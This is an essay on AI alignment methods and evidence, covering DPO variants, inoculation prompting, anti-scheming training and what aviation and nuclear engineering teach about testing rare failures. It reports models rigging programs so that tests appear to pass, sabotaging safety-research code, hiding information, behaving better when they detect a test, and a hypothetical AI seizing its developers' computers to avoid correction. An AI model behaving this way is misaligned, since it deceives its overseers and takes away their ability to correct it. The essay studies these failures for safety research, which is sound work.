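Suppose the starting model gives a decent default answer half the time, and gives an excellent answer and a terrible one with a probability of 1 in 2,000 each. In 1,000 comparisons, which contain 2,000 answers, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears. The data then can't show which one is excellent, and a learned reward may favour the terrible one. If that reward is 0.5 for the default and 1 for the terrible answer, and β is 0.05, the DPO formula makes the model give the terrible answer about 96% of the time.

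Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces log z with z + log z, where z is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. The extra term penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. In the example, χPO gives the terrible answer at most about 2% of the time. The general idea, called pessimism, is to treat an answer as bad until the data show that it is good.

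χPO provably produces a model nearly as good as any model whose typical answers are well represented in the data. DPO's guarantee is much weaker because it needs data that cover every model DPO might produce. But the proof for χPO assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the starting model wrote the answers they compared. Developers often break the second assumption. The popular UltraFeedback data set, for example, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4.

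*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption. Its method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into several parts and trains a separate version of the model on each. It then bases an answer's probability on the lowest probability that any version gives it. If three versions give an answer probabilities of 40%, 35% and 2%, PEPO starts from roughly 2%, then rescales so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

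They trained models on UltraFeedback and measured how often a judge preferred the new model's answers to the starting model's. With DPO, this win rate rose and then dropped sharply as training continued. With PEPO and enough versions, it rose and stayed up. PEPO's best win rate was also higher than χPO's, at 76.1% versus 70.7% on a Llama model and 87.2% versus 82.8% on a Mistral model. The theory predicted that too many versions would hurt, since each would learn from less data, and this happened on two of the three models.

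This is the best evidence here for a theory-derived training method, but the proof itself does not cover the experiment. It treats every question and every answer as a separate item, so nothing the model learns about one carries over to another. In simplified form, the bound on the lost reward includes the factor

√(questions × answers² / comparisons)

With the roughly 61,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback, this factor would be about 128 even if there were only 1,000 possible questions and 1,000 possible answers. The other factors make the bound even larger, so it exceeds the greatest possible loss and guarantees nothing. Barla and colleagues suggest that their good results may mean the simplified setting is accurate enough. The results could also be good because averaging or comparing several models usually helps, as it did for deep ensembles, which have no such proof.

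*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes more limited claims for its theory. It applies pessimism to a simpler procedure, in which a model writes several answers and a reward model picks one. The paper proves that pessimism can help in a simplified setting, which is explicitly not meant as a realistic model of language. The proof still helps researchers decide what to try, much as TRPO's theorem led to a practical method that the theorem didn't cover.

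### Inoculation prompting

*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model theory, concludes that understanding lags far behind engineering success. Some of the most effective recent alignment methods came from experiments rather than theory.

One method began with a control experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The control used the same code, but the user asked for it to be insecure for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Training on those examples hardly changed the model's other behaviour.

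In October 2025, two teams turned this into a training method called inoculation prompting. It adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then removes that instruction when people use the model. In a simple demonstration, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

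Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) tested the method on a more serious problem. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that made every test appear to pass. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive and sometimes sabotaged code for safety research. Ordinary RLHF made it behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

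The researchers then changed one line of the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the broader misalignment fell by 75–90%.

Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising. If the prompt already explains why the model is writing in Spanish, training does less to make it always write in Spanish. If this is right, an instruction should protect better when it already produces the behaviour before training. Nevan Wichers and colleagues, the other team, found that this was generally true. Developers can therefore compare instructions without training a model on each one.

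This understanding of the mechanism is partial, and it came after the discovery. The method requires developers to know which behaviour to name, so they can't inoculate against a fault that nobody has noticed. The model also learns the behaviour, and may show it again if a user's request resembles the training instruction.

### Anti-scheming training

An AI system schemes if it pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to reduce covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about a short set of written principles before acting. The principles prohibited deceiving people and required the models to report conflicts between instructions instead of resolving them secretly.

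The researchers tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold for both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The reduction held under a moderate distribution shift, but some of the remaining failures were serious.

The reduction may be partly misleading, for the same reason as Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean record. After the training, the models mentioned more often that they might be in a test. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness caused part of the improvement, so it is unclear how much the training would help in real use.

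### AI agents as alignment researchers

If alignment methods can come from trial and error, AI agents could help find them, because they can run many more trials than people can. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, for example, agents beat human researchers at reducing failures in small models (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, August 2026).

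The agents did not need a theory of deception because each failure already had a test, so the term "well-characterized" in the title is important. The experiment shows that a search can find good remedies once someone has turned a problem into a score. It is weaker evidence about problems that nobody can yet measure, where researchers have to judge a proposal by the reasons behind it.

Current models are poor at judging alignment ideas. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would often score between 45% and 55%, so the model was only slightly better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in November, two scored near chance and one below it. This suggests that greater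 general ability has not yet made models better at this task. For now, automated research is likely to speed up heuristic methods more than theoretical ones.

### Cheating rates across leading models

Companies combine many of these methods, and the resulting models behave very differently from one another. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

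| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These scores are a poor way to compare the companies' approaches to alignment, because differences between models from one company can be larger than differences between companies. The two Google models are 55 points apart, while the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within about 7 points of each other.

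The models also differ in size, ability, data and the amount of training they received, and no company publishes its full method. A model trained on similar scenarios would score well whatever its company's philosophy. Some models may also recognise the scenarios as tests. To compare two training methods, researchers would have to apply both to the same starting model with the same amount of data and computing power, as Li did for mathematics.

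One leading model almost never cheats in these scenarios, so frequent cheating is avoidable in them, but we can't tell from the figures which part of the model's training was responsible.

### Training on rules, examples or reasons

Anti-scheming training draws on moral principles, but as a technique it is still heuristic. Some developers nevertheless expect moral principles to make a model more reliable, reasoning that a model that understands why a rule exists can apply it to cases the rule's writers never considered.

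*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test by Anthropic. In constitutional AI training, an AI compares answers according to written principles, and its choices replace human ones. The researchers compared a detailed list of principles with a single instruction, roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalised well from the single instruction. For example, they stopped expressing a desire for power, although the instruction did not mention it. But the detailed principles gave better control over specific kinds of harm.

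That experiment compared general rules with specific ones, and did not test whether giving reasons helps. The work on insecure code comes closer. Betley and colleagues kept the code the same and changed only the stated reason for writing it, which determined whether the model became broadly misaligned. The inoculation experiments had the same result with cheating. So the reason that accompanies an example can strongly affect what a model learns from it. However, these experiments used reasons to limit the spread of bad behaviour, so they don't show that explaining good behaviour will make it spread to new situations equally well.

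Developers are already acting on this idea. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, explains the reasons for most of its guidance. It warns that training a model to follow a rigid rule can have unintended effects. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this would not help them, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

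OpenAI moved in a similar direction in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). It reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI made these changes because it expects more capable models to face situations more often that their instructions don't cover, where they will need judgement. The company is exploring training methods that would teach models why the principles matter.

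Developers could test this prediction about distribution shift by training two copies of a model on the same good answers, including the reasons for only one of them, and then comparing the copies on situations unlike any in the training data. Meanwhile, OpenAI has kept boundaries that its models may not cross, whatever their judgement. This is sensible because the detailed principles in Anthropic's experiment controlled specific harms better.

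## Whether the record applies to systems that cannot be tested to failure

Almost all the comparisons so far involved failures that researchers could count, such as cheating, so they could retrain the model and count again. A much more capable AI might fail in a way that nobody could observe and then repair, for example by taking over the computers its developers would need to correct it. Nobody has data on such failures, so it is unclear whether evidence about milder ones carries over.

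Engineers faced a version of this problem when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors.

### How long a test would have to run

Regulators want each critical system on an airliner to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this target is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in any given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

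By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this requirement takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that barely met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing.

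Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record tells us about the future. If an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, then

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about one chance in a million of running a billion.

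Developers can repair the faults they find during testing, but the returns diminish because the faults that cause failures most often show up first. In the tests of one military command system, the average time to the next failure less than quadrupled while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

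The same limit applies to experiments that compare methods. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can show which of two ways of building software is more reliable only if failures are common enough for researchers to count them. A method that is better when failure rates are around one in a thousand could be worse when they are around one in a billion, and no feasible experiment would reveal this. The tests that compared DPO with PPO, and heuristic privacy defences with DP-SGD, all involved frequent failures.

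### Running more copies

Testers don't have to use a single machine. The table shows how long it would take to accumulate three billion hours.

| Copies running at once | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 3,420 years |
| 10,000 | 34 years |
| 1,000,000 | 125 days |

A large AI company could run a million copies of a model for a test, while nobody could build a million aircraft for one, so this reply is much stronger for AI than it was for aviation. However, the company will also deploy many copies. If a million copies are in use and each fails once in a billion hours, one fails about every six weeks.

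Some systems can also be tested faster than they operate. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it takes about as long as real use. But Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system makes one decision a month, and testers can check each decision in a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days instead of 1.14 million years. An AI that occasionally approves a major action might be testable in this way.

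Both shortcuts assume that the test inputs resemble real ones and that someone notices every failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was now whether the simulation could be trusted. Extra hours of testing also add almost no evidence if a model recognises tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did, because a million copies of it will recognise the simulation too.

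None of this sets a fixed limit for all software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini likewise said they had never proposed a universal number, and that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

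### Starting from past success or a proof

Engineers rarely know nothing about a new system. They may have used the same method successfully before. If they start with no opinion about a method and it then succeeds n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

A company whose alignment method has worked on ten models in a row could therefore be 11/12, or about 92%, confident about the next. That is a weak basis for releasing something that could cause a catastrophe. The figure is also too optimistic if the next model is much more capable, because the formula treats all eleven models as examples of the same kind of system. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

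A proof is a different kind of prior evidence. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that proofs and careful development are evidence that a system has no faults at all, rather than direct evidence that it fails at some particular low rate. They called the probability that a system has no faults its "probability of perfection".

This distinction matters a great deal over long periods. If engineers are justifiably 99% confident that a system contains no dangerous fault, it has at least a 99% chance of running for a billion hours without a dangerous failure. An observer who knew only that the system had passed 10,000 hours of tests without such a failure would put that chance at about 1 in 100,000.

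Tests can then strengthen the case. If any remaining fault would cause a failure once in 1,000 hours on average, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure reduce the 1% doubt to less than one in a million. The same test result would barely change the doubt if the fault would cause a failure only once in a million hours.

The 99% is hard to justify. It has to cover the specification and the model of the world as well as the proof, and engineers could estimate it only from the record of similar proofs. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often supposedly proved properties turn out to be false. The studies of verified compilers and servers suggest that errors are rare inside a machine-checked proof but common around it. No such record exists for the alignment of a general-purpose AI.

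### Adding safeguards

Developers can also combine several imperfect protections, so that a catastrophe requires all of them to fail together. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three teams each write a version of the same program, and a voting system follows the majority. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together in about 3 in a trillion runs. At one run a second, this is about one failure every 100 million hours.

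If failures aren't independent, the calculation is meaningless, and the chance of failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1% an hour. Experiments suggest that independence is a bad assumption. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so an input that causes one team's program to fail is more likely to cause another's to fail.

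Testing can't rule out rare shared failures either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and all of them share a fault that appears once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it. Engineers who then assumed the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

AI developers who use one language model to monitor another have the same problem, since the two may have learned from much of the same text. A safeguard that works in a different way is more likely to fail at different times. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, lacked such a safeguard because its designers had replaced the usual hardware safety locks with software checks. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave massive overdoses in seven accidents. Leveson recounts this in an essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering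 Newsletter* (2021).

British guidance for nuclear power accounted for the limits of testing by having engineers assume that safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times they needed it, however good it seemed, so they had to provide other protection too. This works for a reactor because engineers can build a simple shutdown system that doesn't depend on the main controls. Leveson praised a Canadian one with only about 6,000 lines of code, which engineers could check by formal methods as well as by testing. Such a system is harder to build for an AI that can anticipate it and work around it.

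### Why a reason might carry over

Each of these replies requires some reason to expect untested cases to resemble tested ones. Philosophers have long discussed the similar question of whether evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. Anna watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the apparently random results and adds "heads" for the next toss. Ben wrote down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 have all been correct. Most people would trust Ben's "heads" far more than Anna's.

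Marc Lange changed one detail of Maher's example by making the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. We then trust Anna about as much as Ben, because everyone can see a pattern that connects the first 99 tosses to the next one. In Maher's version, Ben's success is the only sign of such a connection.

Suppose a developer adds a separate patch for each of 99 failed tests. The model now passes all 99, but if the patches are unrelated, that is little evidence that it will pass a hundredth. Understanding the mechanism can connect the tested cases to untested ones. For example, researchers who found a circuit that counts brackets by averaging predicted an error on long lists before they had tested any.

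Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the advantage of prediction differently. Data usually contain some noise, so a theory that fits them too closely has probably fitted the noise as well, and will do worse on new data. This is overfitting. One way to guard against it is to score a model by

log P(data | best-fitting version) − k

where k is the number of values that its designer can adjust. Suppose one model has 3 adjustable values and a fit of −50, and another has 12 and a fit of −45. Their scores are −53 and −57. The simpler model fits the known data worse but should predict new data better.

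Hitchcock and Sober argue that if we can calculate these scores, it doesn't matter which scientist predicted the data and which one built a theory after seeing it. This history matters when we don't know how someone built a theory, because a correct prediction is then evidence that they did not overfit. They suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a defective method only if nothing guards against overfitting.

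A developer who tunes a heuristic method on some tests and then checks it on others she held out has made a genuine prediction, even if she can't explain why the method works. Anthropic did this with its automated researchers. But held-out tests guard only against overfitting to the tests used for tuning. If both sets leave out the same dangerous situation, success on the held-out set is little evidence of how the method would handle it.

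A score that counts a neural network's adjustable values is about as uninformative as the bounds based on its size. Networks can fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. *What is overfitting* (2021) argues that this is puzzling only if we expect simpler models to generalise better. We therefore have to rely more on how developers trained and tested a network.

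### Theories chosen after the fact

Researchers also adjust theories to fit known results. Deep ensembles worked well before some researchers defended them as approximate Bayesian averages, so Bayesian theory did not predict their success. A theorist can try many sets of axioms and publish the one whose consequences match what already works. A reader who sees only that set will overrate the evidence for it, just as they would if a developer tried 20 models and reported only the one that passed a safety test.

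John Maynard Keynes thought that the special value of prediction was "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis someone proposes before seeing the data is stronger because it usually has other grounds in its favour, and that a lucky guess gains no support from coming before the data. On this view, a derivation supports an alignment method only as much as we have independent reasons to believe the derivation's assumptions.

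Colin Howson pointed out that a hypothesis can be well supported even if someone built it entirely from the data. If 300 of 1,000 tickets drawn from an urn are black, we can conclude that about 30% of all the tickets in it are black. We know how the draws relate to the urn, so generalising carries little risk. A failure rate that developers measure in tests is reliable for the same reason, as long as real use resembles the tests.

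Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, even finds one respect in which predicting a result is worse than fitting a theory to existing data. A researcher who has publicly predicted a result has more motive to manipulate the data to match it.

By Deborah Mayo's standard, a test of a hypothesis is good if the hypothesis would probably have failed it if it were false. This standard avoids the question of timing and applies equally to theories and heuristics. The sparse-autoencoder experiment was a good test, by this standard, of the claim that meaningful features make classifiers more robust, and the claim failed. A safety test that a model can recognise is a poor test of whether the model is aligned, because a misaligned model might also pass it.

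A theory therefore justifies confidence about untested cases only if it has survived tests it could easily have failed. A derivation is not enough, since invariant risk minimisation had one and did no better than ordinary training when tested on real photographs.

### When machines worked and when they became safe

Both sides of the debate about theory appeal to the history of engineering. LeCun argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, citing the steam engine and the aeroplane. He took a more moderate position in a talk listed in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019), saying that aerodynamics "largely" followed the aeroplane and that trial and error is legitimate but inefficient. RESI draws the opposite lesson from aviation. It says early engineers relied on "fly-fix-fly", repairing whatever went wrong and flying again, until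 they could model hazards such as turbulence well enough to design against them.

These claims can both be true, because LeCun's concerns when a machine first worked and RESI's concerns when it became safe.

He is right about the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built a practical one in 1712, and Sadi Carnot did not publish the work that founded thermodynamics until 1824. But according to Leveson, when high-pressure engines spread after 1800, their boilers began to explode. On American steamboats, 233 explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Engineers added safety valves and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, yet the number of explosions kept rising. They did not understand what happened inside a boiler, and operators overrode the devices to get more work out of the engines.

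The US government then helped pay for a six-year study by the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. Its researchers deliberately burst small boilers and disproved several popular theories about the causes of explosions. In 1852 Congress passed a law that reduced the number of steamboat accidents. Experiments and regulation therefore made boilers safer before scientists fully understood how boilers produce steam.

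Enforcement also mattered. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain, which enforced high standards, and 383 in the United States, which had only about twice the population. Engineers in both countries could read the same science, so differences in knowledge probably don't explain the gap.

LeCun's claim needs some qualification in the case of aviation. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, well before anyone had a mathematical theory that could predict the lift of a real wing. But when their early gliders produced less lift than they expected from published figures, they built a wind tunnel and measured about 200 wing shapes rather than relying on trial flights alone.

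The best support for RESI's reading comes from flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the passing air and can tear off a wing within seconds. Learning about flutter through fly-fix-fly can kill the pilot. In 1935 Theodore Theodorsen published a method for calculating the speed at which flutter begins, so designers could keep an aircraft below that speed.

But fly-fix-fly continued after engineers had a model. In 1959 and 1960, two Lockheed Electra airliners broke up in flight because damaged engine mounts had let a propeller wobble, which made the wing flutter. Researchers had correctly described this kind of wobble in 1938, but the Electra was safe from it only if its mounts were stiff, and that assumption had stopped being true.

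Tests have also misled engineers. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two broke apart in 1954 after fewer than 1,300 flights each. Before the crashes, a test section of the cabin had survived about 18,000 pressure cycles. But engineers had earlier overloaded that section to check its strength, which slightly stretched the metal and made it more resistant to cracks than the cabins in service. Investigators found the cause by putting a whole Comet in a tank of water and varying the pressure until the cabin burst.

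Aviation also shows that people can achieve very low failure rates without being able to demonstrate them beforehand. *Design for Validation* reports that when the Airbus A320 introduced computerised flight controls to airliners, an official at the British regulator admitted that the regulator could not fully verify the software. The A320 went on to have a good safety record. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) argues that calculations of a new airliner's reliability work in practice even though they can't work in principle, and that this gives us no reason to trust similar calculations for nuclear reactors.

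This is probably because airliners change slowly and fly a great deal. Each new design keeps much of the previous one, thousands of aircraft test it every day, and investigators study each crash. Aviation therefore met the conditions for repeated correction, though many people died in the process. There are far fewer reactors, and they have less in common. Like airliners, AI models are heavily used, but developers replace them within months and often don't know what has changed.

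### Relying on a calculation alone

Boilers and aircraft became safe partly because engineers could watch them fail. There are very few cases where people couldn't risk a single failure and had to rely on a calculation instead. The clearest is the first atomic bomb. In 1942 physicists worried that the explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. They couldn't test this safely, so they calculated how fast such a reaction would gain and lose energy, and concluded that it would lose energy faster and die out. The test in July 1945 went ahead and did not ignite the atmosphere.

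The same laboratory, Los Alamos, designed the hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 as Castle Bravo. Physicists expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it was about 15 million. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the reaction. The fallout contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Both calculations used well-tested physics, and the second was wrong because of a single false assumption. Alignment researchers have no equally accurate equations for how a trained network behaves. A similar calculation about an advanced AI would depend on more assumptions, and researchers would have fewer measurements to check them against.
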